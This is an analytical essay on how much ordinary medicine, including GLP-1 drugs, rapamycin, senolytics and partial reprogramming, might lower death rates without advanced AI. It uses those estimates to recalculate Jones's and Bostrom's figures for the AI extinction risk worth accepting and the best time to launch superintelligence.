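Pandey and colleagues calculated in *Estimating the lives that could be saved by expanded access to weight-loss drugs* (2024) that weight-loss drugs were preventing about 8,600 American deaths a year with the access people had at the time, and could prevent about 42,000 a year if everyone eligible had access. The larger figure is about 1.4% of American deaths.

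The reinsurer Swiss Re projected in 2025 that the drugs could lower American mortality by 6.4% by 2045. Under the Gompertz law, a reduction of that size at every adult age would add about 0.7 years to life expectancy. The projected reduction averages 0.33% a year over 20 years, so even an exceptionally successful group of drugs would supply only about a third of the progress needed to lower death rates by 1% a year.

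### Progress during a delay of five to ten years

If advanced AI were delayed by five to ten years, medical progress during that time would depend mostly on treatments already in trials or in use. A compound discovered today would usually need a few years of laboratory and animal tests, then another seven to ten years of trials and review, so even a spectacular discovery would probably reach few patients before the late 2030s.

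The drugs now in late trials don't suggest a sudden acceleration. Companies launched an average of 78 new drugs a year worldwide over the past five years, and the IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 a year over the next five, based on the number of drugs in late trials and past success rates. How quickly people adopt GLP-1 drugs and get their blood pressure under control will probably matter more in this period than any treatment still in the lab.

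This makes the baseline easier to forecast for a short delay than for one lasting several decades. During a short delay, better methods of discovery, including the AI tools that laboratories already use, would have little time to lower death rates. A new epidemic could still make the forecast wrong, as could a drug already in trials that proved as effective as the HIV drug combinations.

### The same obstacles for treatments designed by AI

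Bostrom accepts that trials and worldwide roll-out would hold back medical breakthroughs from AI systems that fall just short of general human ability, so he doesn't expect them to lower death rates quickly. In his basic model, however, the death rate drops as soon as a successful launch of superintelligence takes place. If the resulting treatments took L years to reach people, the average remaining life after a successful launch would be

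V = (1 − e^(−m₀L))/m₀ + e^(−m₀L)/m₁

instead of 1/m₁. The first part is the time people live while they wait for treatment. The second is the long life that follows, multiplied by the chance of surviving until then.

With Bostrom's values, a ten-year lag lowers V from 1,400 years to about 1,100, because at his high death rate 22% of people die before the treatments arrive. If the choice is to launch now or never, the highest risk worth taking falls only from 97% to 96%. In the earlier example, where the risk of catastrophe starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the lag adds about a month to the best wait of 9.4 years. The lag has so little effect because postponing the launch by a year still postpones every treatment by a year. It would matter more if AI offered a smaller medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, a ten-year lag would lower the highest risk worth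 taking from 33% to 28%.

The lag could be a much stronger reason to wait if trials can begin before the launch. Bostrom suggests that a medical breakthrough might come from specialised uses of a powerful system that don't require its full release. If developers held the system back for several years but let medical researchers use it, trials of the treatments it designed could take place during the pause. Fewer people would then die because of the pause than his basic model implies.

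AI might also shorten the trials, though so far it has not made drug development faster overall. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-assisted drugs from small companies recently succeeded in Phase I, well above the rate for similar drugs developed without AI. In Phase II they succeeded about as often as other drugs, and too few had reached Phase III to judge. The sample is small, but the results suggest that AI is better at designing safe molecules than at predicting which ones will help patients.

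Very effective treatments would need smaller or shorter trials. By a standard formula, a trial with two equal groups must record about 31/(ln h)² deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, where h is the death rate with treatment divided by the rate without it. For a drug as effective as semaglutide appeared to be, h is 0.81, so the trial must record about 700 deaths. If a treatment halved the death rate, about 65 deaths would be enough.

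Trials can also be quick when the outcome is common and appears soon. *Factors associated with acceleration of clinical development for infectious diseases* reports that medicines against infections spent a median of 7.3 years in clinical development, but the fastest Covid-19 vaccines spent only eight months. Researchers could count infections within weeks of vaccinating people. Heart disease and ageing take much longer to kill. Regulators could approve treatments for them based on blood tests, as the FDA did with lovastatin, but the deaths in the clofibrate trial show how such tests can mislead.

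A treatment that made people feel younger might spread faster than statins did, at least in rich countries, because people would have a more obvious reason to want it. Safety testing would be harder to speed up. If the treatment caused cancer after ten years, doctors would have to wait ten years to find out, unless AI could predict the harm well enough for regulators to trust the prediction.

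## Whether medicine aimed at ageing could break the trend without advanced AI

Official forecasts extend past trends, and most drug trials test a treatment for one disease, so both mostly leave out treatments that slow or reverse ageing itself. Such a treatment is the most plausible way for ordinary medicine to progress much faster than it has so far, because it could add more years of life than curing a single disease, which adds only a few before another disease kills the patient.

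Heart disease, cancer, stroke and dementia all become far more common with age, so a treatment that kept people in the condition of someone seven or eight years younger would lower their risk of all four and roughly halve their risk of dying. By contrast, *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) points out that American life expectancy rose by only 1.9 years in the first 19 years of this century, although death rates from heart disease fell by 37.4% and those from cancer by 27.3%.

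### Rapamycin and the mouse trials

The best evidence that drugs can slow ageing in mammals comes from the Interventions Testing Program, a series of mouse trials supported by the US National Institute on Aging. The program uses genetically varied mice of both sexes, repeats each trial at three sites and publishes its failures. Many other studies use a single inbred strain, or compare treated mice with untreated ones that die unusually young. In the program's trials, fourteen drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex, and seven single drugs have raised median lifespan by 12% or more.

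Rapamycin has extended lifespan in mice more than any other single drug, raising the median by 23% in males and 26% in females. Adding acarbose, a diabetes drug, brought the gain in males to 29%. Another research group combined rapamycin with the cancer drug trametinib and reported gains of 27% in males and 35% in females (reviewed in Lamming, 2026, *Bench to bedside*).

Transplant patients take rapamycin, a compound made by bacteria from Easter Island's soil, to stop their immune systems attacking the new organ. The drug blocks mTOR, a protein that promotes growth when nutrients are plentiful. When mTOR is less active, cells build less new material and recycle more of their worn-out parts. Researchers have known since 1935 that eating much less lengthens rodents' lives, and it probably does so partly through processes that overlap with these.

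Few candidates do as well as rapamycin. *Dynamics of genetic and somatic trade-offs in ageing and mortality* reports that the program has tested 62 drugs and that about a quarter had positive effects. Austad and colleagues say that only about 15% work at the first dose tried. Nine of the fourteen successes lengthened the lives of males only. Canagliflozin, another diabetes drug, shortened the lives of females that started it at 16 months, perhaps because it builds up in their blood to about three times the level in old males.

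Rapamycin also extends lifespan in mice that start taking it late in life, which matters for people who are already old, but the benefit is smaller. In Lamming's table of results, males that started the highest dose at 20 months lived 11% longer and females 15% longer, about half the gain of mice that started at nine months.

### What the mouse results could mean for people

Austad and colleagues describe a hypothetical drug that would lengthen healthy human life by about 25%, as rapamycin does in mice. For Americans that would mean almost 20 more years. But the same mouse results are compatible with much smaller gains in humans, depending on how the drug affects death rates.

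*Analysis of lifespan across diversity outbred mouse studies identifies multiple longevity-associated loci* reports two experiments in which female mice from another genetically varied population took rapamycin from 16 months of age. Their death rates from then on were 23% lower than those of untreated mice in one experiment and 26% lower in the other, but their median lifespan did not rise. If a drug lowered human death rates by a quarter at every adult age, people would gain about three years of life under the Gompertz law (ln(1/0.75)/0.093).

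A drug might instead slow the rise in death rates with age. One economic analysis that Austad and colleagues cite assumes a slowdown of 20%. If the slowdown began at age 50, a 50-year-old would gain about five years.

| Effect of the drug in people | Approximate gain in years |
|---|---|
| Whole life becomes 25% longer | 20 |
| Death rates rise 20% more slowly from age 50 | 5 |
| Death rates fall by 25% at every adult age | 3 |

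The original data give some reason to prefer the lower rows. *Rapamycin-mediated lifespan increase in mice is dose and sex dependent* (Miller, Harrison and colleagues, 2014) reported the 23% and 26% gains in median lifespan. If rapamycin had slowed ageing evenly, the longest-lived mice should have gained the same percentage. But the age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by only 8% in males and 11% in females. The researchers also fitted the Gompertz law to the deaths and found that rapamycin had lowered death rates overall without slowing their rise with age. They warned that these estimates are very uncertain.

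Mice also die of different causes than people do. Cancer kills about 80% of the mice in the program, compared with 22% of Americans, and rapamycin can suppress tumours directly. Treated mice also had fewer signs of ageing in the heart, liver and tendons, so the drug does more than suppress tumours. Still, a drug that mainly delayed cancer would do much less for people than for mice.

Laboratory conditions probably hide some of the harm too. Rapamycin can weaken the immune system and raise blood fats and blood sugar. Mice live in clean cages and rarely develop clogged arteries, so these side effects do them little harm. Some of the harm may come from high continuous doses, which eventually disrupt a second group of proteins that includes mTOR. Lamming's laboratory found that occasional doses largely avoid this disruption in mice and still lengthen their lives, but dosing this way may be less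 effective.

A drug can look better than it is when the untreated animals in a study die early. The largest gain from rapamycin alone in Lamming's table is 43%, in a study where untreated male mice lived only 509 days. The treated males lived about 730 days, less than untreated males usually live in the program's trials. Results also vary in roundworms, a much simpler species. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes one experiment in which rapamycin lengthened their lives by 9% and another in which it raised their maximum lifespan by 29%.

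Monkeys are a better guide to humans, but the results so far are mixed. Two long American studies fed rhesus monkeys less than usual. The monkeys lived longer in one but not in the other, where the comparison group was already leaner. In preliminary results from a trial of 66 middle-aged marmosets, a small monkey, those given rapamycin lived 15% longer. But *Inhibition of mTORC1 by rapamycin results in feedback activation of AktS473* reports that the drug worsened signs of osteoarthritis in marmosets and female mice.

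Nobody has shown that rapamycin lengthens human life. Lamming describes a pilot study in which it improved several measures of heart function in older men. In people with mild cognitive impairment, a low dose did not change markers of Alzheimer's disease, probably because too little of the drug reached the fluid around the brain.

### Clearing old cells or resetting them

Some damaged cells stop dividing but don't die. These senescent cells become more common with age, and many release substances that inflame the tissue around them. Senolytic drugs are meant to kill them. In 2016, scientists at the Mayo Clinic tested the idea in mice genetically altered so that a drug would destroy many of their senescent cells. Median lifespan rose by about a quarter. Two years later, a pair of senolytic drugs lengthened the remaining lives of mice more than two years old by 36%. Mice that old have little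 time left, so their total lifespan rose by a much smaller percentage.

Later tests have been discouraging. The Interventions Testing Program found that fisetin, a plant compound already taken as a senolytic supplement, did not lengthen the lives of mice or remove senescent cells from the three tissues examined. In 2020, an injected senolytic from Unity Biotechnology relieved people's arthritic knees no better than a placebo. Austad and colleagues question the whole approach because "senescent" seems to cover several kinds of cell that may have little in common. If they are right, a drug that kills one kind could leave most of the problem untouched.

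Partial reprogramming is more ambitious, because it aims to make old cells young again. Chemical tags on a cell's DNA help determine which genes are active, and the pattern of these tags changes with age. Four proteins called Yamanaka factors can erase so much of this pattern that an adult cell turns back into a stem cell. Partial reprogramming stops the process earlier, in the hope that a skin or nerve cell will regain a youthful pattern without changing type. Many researchers leave out one of the four factors, c-Myc, because it can promote cancer.

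The most striking result in normally ageing mice comes from the company Rejuvenate Bio, which gave the other three factors to mice about 124 weeks old. The treated mice lived a median of 18.5 more weeks, compared with 8.9 for untreated mice. This roughly doubled their remaining life but increased their total lifespan by only about 7%.

The first human test is under way. In January 2026, the FDA allowed Life Biosciences, a company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, to test its gene therapy ER-100 (Fortune, 2026). The treatment carries the same three factors into the eyes of people with glaucoma or NAION, a sudden loss of blood flow to the optic nerve. Life Biosciences (2026) announced in June that the first participant had received it. According to *Is biological age reversible?*, a conference report, the treatment had reversed changes in DNA tags linked to NAION in monkeys'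 retinal cells.

The trial mainly tests safety and measures eyesight as a secondary aim. Success would show that doctors can use partial reprogramming in one organ without serious harm. Lowering death rates would require treating the heart, blood vessels, brain and other organs, where a few cells that lost their identity or became cancerous could kill the patient.

### Why proof in people takes so long

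The best-known plan for testing a drug against human ageing is TAME, short for Targeting Aging with Metformin. Metformin is a cheap diabetes drug. Fight Aging!'s *A Review of the Present State of Data for Metformin* describes a trial that would follow 3,000 people without diabetes, aged 65 to 79, for four years. It would count heart disease, cancer, cognitive decline and deaths together, instead of testing for an effect on each.

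A trial of this size needs such a combined measure because too few volunteers would die for it to rely on deaths alone. It would have to record about 375 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction in the death rate. At the national death rate, only about 260 volunteers would die in four years, and people who join trials tend to be healthier than average. TAME could therefore show that metformin delays disease without showing how many years of life it adds.

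Scientists have argued for the trial for nearly a decade, and the FDA has accepted the combined measure. Austad and colleagues say the trial has not started because of its cost, about $50 million. Metformin is off patent, so no company could earn much from a positive result. In the interview *Nir Barzilai*, the scientist leading the effort says the plan is now with ARPA-H, a US government agency for ambitious health research, and is on hold. He expects Eli Lilly to run a similar trial of a GLP-1 drug, which he thinks would need only about 2,000 people.

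A GLP-1 drug may be a better choice, because the evidence for metformin is disputed. The mouse program did not find that metformin had a significant effect on lifespan. Barzilai replies that a later analysis of its data shows a benefit in the second half of life. A British study found that diabetics on metformin died at a lower rate than people without diabetes, but a similar Danish study did not confirm this. Barzilai considers both studies flawed. A randomised trial is the obvious way to settle the dispute, and the lack of one after so many years is a sign of how slowly the field moves.

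Dogs share people's homes and age several times faster, so trials in dogs can give earlier results. Researchers are testing whether weekly rapamycin lengthens the lives of large, middle-aged pet dogs. They had enrolled 158 dogs by 2025 and have no results yet. The company Loyal is testing LOY-002, a daily pill for older dogs, in 1,300 animals at 70 clinics. Loyal (2026) announced in January that the FDA had accepted its safety evidence, having already accepted that the drug could reasonably be expected to work. The company plans to apply for conditional approval in 2027.

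Conditional approval would come before full proof that the pill lengthens life. The main trial began in December 2023 and should take about four years. Loyal said in February 2025 that it expected to meet the remaining requirements by the end of that year, but the schedule has since slipped.

A reliable early sign that a treatment was slowing ageing would save years of testing. Austad and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers measured 1,051 chemical features in the blood of year-old mice on five treatments known to lengthen life. The researchers trained a machine-learning model on four of the treatments and tested whether it could recognise the fifth. In males, it succeeded whichever treatment was left out. If the same changes appeared in people, scientists could compare several drugs within a year and run long trials only on the best ones. But the researchers have not yet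 shown that the model can reject drugs that don't work, and a change in blood chemistry doesn't guarantee a longer life.

The XPrize Healthspan competition also relies on faster measures. It offers $101 million to teams that improve muscle, brain and immune function in older people. *Which Anti-Aging Ideas Actually Work?* (Park, 2026) describes the ten finalists announced in August. One team gives people tiny particles from parsley cells and has reported less inflammation in a group of 40. Several other entries are at a similarly early stage, and the contest will measure health and strength, not survival.

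### Preserving the dying

Advocates of brain preservation propose a different way to help people who would otherwise die too soon to benefit from future medicine. Doctors would use chemicals and cold to preserve the structure of a dying person's brain, then store it until someone could repair the body or recreate the mind in a computer. If this worked, waiting for safer AI would do less harm, because some of the people who died in the meantime could still be revived.

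Brain preservation would work only if several conditions all held. Long-term memory and personality would have to depend on lasting physical structure, mainly the connections between nerve cells. The procedure would have to begin before that structure decays, which happens soon after the heart stops. An organisation would then have to keep the brain safe for decades or longer, and future technology would have to be able to restore a mind from it. For people who hope to survive as a computer simulation, the simulation would also have to be them and not a copy.

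Some evidence supports the early steps. Patients can recover from deep cooling that stops all electrical activity in the brain, so memory doesn't depend on continuous activity. In 2018 researchers won a prize for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells remained visible under an electron microscope. No present technology can revive tissue treated with the fixative they used, and nobody has recovered a memory from a preserved brain.

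When advocates surveyed neuroscientists, the median estimate was a 40% chance that a well-preserved brain would retain its long-term memories. Doctors typically gave a 25% chance that a patient preserved this way could ever be revived. These are opinions about something no one has done, but they suggest that specialists don't think the idea is absurd.

Suppose hospitals preserved a share c of the people who died during a delay in launching superintelligence, and each preserved person had a chance s of revival after a successful launch. The average loss per death would then be 1 − cs times the loss in Bostrom's model. If everyone who died was preserved and the doctors' 25% estimate of s was right, the loss from delay would fall by a quarter. If only a tenth were preserved, it would fall by 2.5%. So far, preservation companies have stored several hundred people, while about 63 million die every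 year.

Advocates reply that anyone who expects superintelligence to master ageing should also expect it to revive a well-preserved brain. That is a fair point about damage that leaves the brain's information intact, but no amount of intelligence could recover information lost before or during preservation. For the next ten or twenty years, the main obstacles are that few hospitals could perform the procedure promptly and most people don't want it.

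### What the experts expect

Researchers who take ageing seriously as a target for medicine disagree widely about how fast progress will be. In 2000, Austad predicted that someone already alive would reach 150. Olshansky disagreed, and the two put money into a fund that is supposed to pay the winner's heirs in 2150. Olshansky supports research to slow ageing but doesn't assume that it will succeed. In 2006, he and three colleagues, including Miller, proposed aiming to delay ageing by seven years.

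De Grey expects far more. He argues that the first treatments need not be very good, because if they gave people in late middle age another 20 years or so, researchers would have that long to develop better ones. In 2004 he wrote that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be 60. In 2021 he put the chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2036 at 50%.

His argument holds only if a first treatment provides those 20 years and better ones keep following. Twenty-two years after he published it, no treatment has been proved to slow human ageing. Austad and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about the mouse results, describe the human evidence for longer healthy life as "essentially absent".

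Commercial optimism has a poor record too. In 2008 GlaxoSmithKline paid $720 million for Sirtris, which Sinclair had co-founded to develop drugs that worked like resveratrol, a compound in red wine. GlaxoSmithKline closed Sirtris's offices five years later without producing a drug for ageing. Resveratrol also failed to lengthen life in the mouse program.

Sceptics have also been wrong, repeatedly naming limits to life expectancy that populations then exceeded. But those gains came from better living conditions and progress against particular diseases, so they are not evidence that scientists will learn to slow ageing. Some current optimism depends on advanced AI, so it is not evidence of how fast medicine would progress without it. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, for example, expects longevity escape velocity in the early 2030s largely because he expects AI to transform medicine.

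### How likely a break in the trend is

Whether a treatment breaks the trend depends on how many people take it as well as how well it works. If half of older people took a drug that lowered their death rates by a quarter, the overall death rate among older people would fall by about 12.5%. That would add only 1.4 years to life expectancy, roughly what ordinary progress adds in a decade. To add three years with the same uptake, the drug would have to halve its users' death rates.

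It is therefore reasonable to define a break as a gain of at least three years beyond the existing trend. A break within 20 years would require either a treatment that worked much better in people than anything has so far, or almost universal use of one about as good as rapamycin appears to be in mice. Trials would have to start soon and succeed the first time. Adoption could also be slow, as statins had reached only a quarter of Americans over 45 about two decades after they went on sale. The probability of a break within 20 years seems to be around 5%.

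Over 40 years the chance is much higher, because researchers could test several generations of treatments and learn from the failures. If there is a one-in-two chance that trials find a treatment with a large effect on human ageing by about 2050, and a one-in-two chance that enough people then take it in time, the chance of both is 25%. The chance of a gain of seven or eight years over the same period is perhaps 10%, and the chance of escape velocity is probably no more than 1 or 2%.

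These numbers are judgements, and well-informed people would choose very different ones. De Grey gave even odds of escape velocity within 15 years. The Social Security trustees leave almost no room for a break in the trend. Even their fast case for falling death rates puts life expectancy after 40 years only about 2.4 years above their central case. No completed trial has yet measured whether a drug slows human ageing, so none contradicts an estimate of 10%, or of 50%, for the chance of a three-year gain within 40 years.

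## The AI tradeoff recalculated under slow, steady and fast medical progress

Jones and Bostrom assume constant death rates, but their formulas work just as well with changing ones, so anyone can check how much their conclusions depend on that assumption. The figures below are recalculations using those formulas, not results that Jones or Bostrom published. Under slow progress, death rates at every age fall by 0.5% a year, under steady progress by 1%, and under fast progress by 2%. The long-run record for older people in rich countries supports a fall of 1 to 1.5% a year.

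### Lower death rates in Jones's model

In Jones's example with γ = 2, AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year and lowers the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and society should accept an extinction risk of up to 29%. If ordinary medicine would have lowered the death rate to 0.75% anyway, welfare without AI is 373 (7/0.0175 − 1/0.0375) instead of 325. If AI still lowers the death rate to 0.5%, welfare with AI stays at 458, and the highest acceptable risk falls to 18.5% (1 − 373/458).

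AI might instead halve the death rate, whatever that rate would otherwise be. It would then reduce 0.75% to 0.375%, welfare with AI would rise to 500, and the cutoff would be 25.4%. The table shows both calculations for other death rates.

| Death rate without AI | Life expectancy without AI in the model | Recalculated cutoff if AI lowers the rate to 0.5% | Recalculated cutoff if AI halves the rate |
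|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 29.0% | 29.0% |
| 0.9% | 111 years | 25.2% | 27.7% |
| 0.75% | 133 years | 18.5% | 25.4% |
| 0.5% | 200 years | 4.3% | 20.5% |

In the last row of the third column, AI adds no further medical benefit, and the remaining 4.3% comes entirely from faster economic growth.

These rows assume that the lower death rate applies from the start, but real progress would be gradual. Suppose instead that the death rate starts at 1%, falls steadily to 0.5% and then stays there. If AI would bring it to 0.5% at once, the cutoff is 19.8% with slow progress, 14.7% with steady progress and 10.5% with fast progress. If AI would halve the rate at every date, the cutoffs are 26.7%, 24.7% and 23.0%.

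Even these figures exaggerate what ordinary medicine is likely to do, because a constant-hazard model turns small falls in the death rate into large gains in life expectancy. Cutting the death rate from 1% to 0.9% lengthens life by a ninth, which for Americans would mean going from 79 years to about 88. Under the Gompertz law, a gain that large would require death rates at every age to fall by 56%, which would take about 80 years of steady progress or 40 years of fast progress. Cutting the death rate to 0.75% lengthens life by a third, which would take more than 240 years of steady progress. The second row is therefore the closest to what ordinary medicine might achieve this century, and it lowers Jones's cutoff by only about four percentage points. The rows below it require a treatment for ageing.

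The same correction applies to AI. If AI only halved actual death rates, American life expectancy would rise by about 7.5 years. In Jones's model, the same proportional gain in life expectancy corresponds to a death rate of about 0.91%, which gives a cutoff of 9%. Growth alone would justify 4.9%. If ordinary medicine had already halved death rates, the cutoff would be 5%. A person who expects only modest medical help from AI should therefore accept much less risk than 29%, and should care a lot about how much of that help would have come without AI.

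### AI as a fixed end point and as a multiplier

The last two columns of the table rest on different assumptions about what AI would do for medicine. One is that AI would take medicine to a fixed end point, however advanced medicine was when the AI arrived. Bostrom assumes this when he supposes that everyone would get the death rate of a healthy person in their early twenties. Ordinary progress then leaves less for AI to add, because it would already have made some of the same gains. The other assumption is that AI multiplies what medicine can already do, so most of the benefit of ordinary progress carries over into the world with AI.

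Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, takes the second view in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). He predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. This would be about a tenfold speedup, so its value depends on what those 50 to 100 years would have brought without AI.

If death rates fall by the same percentage every year, 50 to 100 years of steady progress would lower them by 39 to 63% and add about 5 to 11 years to life expectancy. Slow progress would add about 3 to 5 years and fast progress 11 to 22. All of these gains are far smaller than the one Bostrom assumes.

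AI that only speeds up ordinary medical progress is more valuable when that progress is faster. Suppose AI delivers a century of ordinary progress within ten years. After those ten years, death rates would be lower with AI than without it by 35% of today's level if ordinary progress is slow, 54% if it is steady, and 68% if it is fast. Someone who thinks medicine is running out of discoveries, and that AI would only bring the remaining ones sooner, has rather little reason to hurry AI development. Someone who is pessimistic about ordinary medicine but has great hopes for AI has to believe that AI would find treatments human researchers would not find within a century.

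A constant percentage leaves out the treatments for ageing that a century of research might produce. If human researchers would have found those treatments within 50 to 100 years, they belong in the later years of the medical baseline. A 20-year-old today will be 70 in 50 years and might live to use them even without AI.

How far AI could compress medical research is also uncertain. *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that developers of text and image generators could improve them quickly because they could see the output right away. The long-term effects of a treatment on the human body take much longer to observe. This is a good reason to expect less compression for ageing than for infections. It also makes it less plausible that AI would reach a fixed end point suddenly, though it might still get there eventually.

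### Bostrom's cutoff and his timing rule

Bostrom's cutoff for launching superintelligence now rather than never barely depends on the baseline. If people could expect 60 more years without superintelligence instead of 40, the cutoff would be 1 − 60/1,400, or 96%, down from 97%. Ordinary progress seems likely to give people now alive far less than 20 extra years. In the British projections for a 26-year-old woman, future progress adds 4.6 years, and even five would leave the cutoff at 97%.

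The baseline matters more if superintelligence would add fewer years of life. In his more cautious example, superintelligence raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, and the cutoff is 33%. If ordinary medicine alone would raise it to 50 years and superintelligence still raised it to 60, the cutoff would fall to 17%. If superintelligence instead raised it from 50 years to 70, the cutoff would be 29%.

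Discounting has a similar effect, because it shrinks the value of the distant centuries that dominate the comparison. If people discount future years at a rate ρ, the cutoff becomes

1 − (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

At a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is 44% when m₀ is 1/40 and 34% when it is 1/60. The same change in m₀ barely affects the acceptable risk for someone who values every year equally.

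Bostrom's rule for the best launch date is more sensitive still. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Putting different death rates into his formula gives these results:

| Yearly death rate before the launch | Recalculated best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1/40, or 2.5% | 0.7 years | 18.6% |
| 1/60, or 1.67% | 4.0 years | 13.1% |
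| 1/80, or 1.25% | 6.6 years | 10.0% |
| 0.76%, today's actual rate | 11.3 years | 6.1% |

At a death rate of 2.5%, people should launch once the risk has fallen to 18.6%. The risk today is 20%, so they need to wait only a few months. At a lower death rate they should wait for a lower risk, and each further reduction takes longer.

The largest change in the table comes from replacing Bostrom's 2.5% with today's actual death rate, and it doesn't depend on any forecast of medical progress. Still, a wait of 11.3 years is somewhat too long, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. If their death rate had reached 1% by the time of the launch, the best wait would be 8.6 years.

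Gradual medical progress makes less difference. In the earlier example where the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the death rate stays at 2.5%, 9.8 years with slow progress, 10.2 with steady progress and 11.2 with fast progress. The differences are small because the rule depends on the death rate around the time of the launch, and even fast progress lowers that rate by only about a fifth in 11 years.

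### Deaths during a delay

Counting deaths gives a similar answer for short delays. If 63 million people died every year, as in 2025, 630 million would die during a ten-year delay. Steady progress would lower that total by about 5% and fast progress by about 9%. The table compares the deaths due to the delay if AI would have halved death rates from the first day. It leaves out population growth and ageing.

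| Ordinary progress | Deaths over ten years | Lives lost to the delay if AI would have halved today's rates | Lives lost if AI would have halved the falling rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 630 million | 315 million | 315 million |
| Slow | 615 million | 300 million | 307 million |
| Steady | 600 million | 285 million | 300 million |
| Fast | 571 million | 256 million | 285 million |

If AI would reduce deaths to the same level however far medicine had advanced, steady progress lowers the death toll from delaying AI by about 10%, twice the percentage by which it lowers total deaths, because ordinary medicine would prevent some of the deaths that AI would otherwise have prevented. If AI would have prevented practically every death, the toll from delay would be the whole figure in the second column. Even with fast progress, hundreds of millions of deaths remain, so ordinary medicine is not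 a reason to dismiss the toll of a ten-year delay.

Over fifty years, slow progress would reduce deaths by about 12% compared with constant death rates, steady progress by 21% and fast progress by 37%. These percentages are too high, because many people saved in the early years would die later in the same period.

The lasting reduction in deaths has an upper limit. Each death that medicine has prevented by the end of the fifty years means one more person alive at that point. In a population that starts at a constant size and has constant births, these extra people can't outnumber one year's births multiplied by the rise in life expectancy, which is about 5.4 years after fifty years of steady progress. Without progress, deaths over the period would equal fifty years' births. The lasting reduction is therefore at most 5.4/50, or 11%, rather than 21%. For fast progress, it is at most 22%, rather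 than 37%.

For long delays, the number of deaths understates the benefit of ordinary medicine. Many of those who still die within the fifty years will have lived several years longer because of it, and a count of years of life would include that gain.

### Bostrom's scenarios of falling and rising death rates

Bostrom considers what would happen if the death rate changed before the launch. He uses his more detailed model, in which researchers learn most about safety soon after a sufficiently capable system exists. They remove risk at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, then 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. He assumes that people discount the future at 3% a year, are somewhat averse to gambling with their lifespans, and expect life to be twice as good after a successful launch.

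In one set of scenarios, the death rate falls to 1/1,400 as soon as the system exists, the same rate that superintelligence would bring. In another set, it doubles to 1/20. The table gives his results for the case where the system already exists, so the only choice is how long to pause.

| Risk today | Death rate doubles to 5% | Death rate stays at 2.5% | Death rate falls to 0.07% | Death rate falls to 0.07%, with 1.5% discounting |
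|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 months | 3.6 months | 4.9 months | 1.3 years |
| 20% | 6.6 months | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years | 6.3 years | 14.9 years |
| 80% | 2.6 years | 6.3 years | 18.0 years | 33.8 years |
| 95% | 5.0 years | 6.3 years | 24.7 years | 41.2 years |

If the death rate falls 35-fold, the best length for a pause stays the same when the risk from AI is 20%, but rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 years when the risk is 50%. Bostrom says the effect is moderate because most of the safety gains come early, and because a 3% discount rate outweighs the death rate once the death rate becomes tiny.

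The first reason explains why 1.3 and 6.3 years appear so often. Safety progress slows from 25% to 5% a year after 1.3 years, and from 5% to 2% after 6.3 years. People have good reason to wait while progress is fast but much less once it slows, so many different assumptions lead to the same two dates.

The second reason is easier to see in the formula. Leaving out the aversion to gambling with lifespans, Bostrom's rule is to launch once the probability of catastrophe has fallen to

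[m₀ + ρ − (q₀/q₁)(m₁ + ρ)]/(m₀ + ρ + r)

where q₀ and q₁ are the values of a year of life before and after the launch, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. While safety improves by 5% a year, this threshold is 37% at the old death rate and 19% at the new one. Although the death rate has fallen by a factor of 35, the threshold has only halved, because the sum m₀ + ρ has fallen only from 5.5% to 3.1%.

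At a death rate of 1/1,400, superintelligence can no longer lengthen anyone's life in the model, so people accept the risk purely to live better. If life after the launch were no better than before, the threshold would be zero, so nobody should accept any risk. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would bring large benefits outside medicine, which is partly why his pauses lengthen only moderately.

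Pauses at high risk are much longer in the last column, partly because it uses a lower discount rate, which would lengthen them even without a medical breakthrough. Pauses are shorter if the system is still years away, because safety research continues in the meantime. If the system arrives in 20 years and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then, an initial risk of 50% calls for a pause of about 11 months at a constant death rate and 1.3 years at the lower one.

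Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time superintelligence appears, they are more likely to rise than fall. AI short of superintelligence might help people make biological weapons or set off a major war, while new medicines need trials and time to spread. He considers a medical breakthrough more plausible if superintelligence is still several decades away.

He adds that people need not wait for a breakthrough before changing their plans. If they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, a 50-year postponement would carry about the same risk of death as less than ten years do now, because the 45 years after the breakthrough would count as only 4.5. Under his simpler timing rule, with an initial risk of catastrophe of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the same drop in the death rate would lengthen the best wait from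 9.4 years to about 32. By then the risk of catastrophe would be below 2%, and the average person's chance of living to see a successful launch would be 81% instead of 64%.

### How likely the breakthrough would have to be

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is. DaystarEld, a commenter on the online version of his paper, considered this a glaring omission. The paper models safety progress in detail, with four stages and eight scenarios, but treats longer life without superintelligence as a side case. In DaystarEld's view, the main tables are therefore based on a near-zero chance of a breakthrough, even though Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough could considerably delay the best launch date.

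Another commenter defended the paper, pointing out that the 97% figure comes only from its simplest model and that Bostrom does examine medical breakthroughs and finds that they justify longer waits. DaystarEld replied that working out what would follow from a breakthrough is different from asking how likely one is in the next 20 to 40 years.

Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make a later launch better for people now alive, but that technical progress has so far been slow. Even a successful treatment might have little effect worldwide if it were expensive. He hoped AI short of superintelligence might speed up the work, and saw this as another reason to pause late rather than early. He acknowledged that he had offered no numbers.

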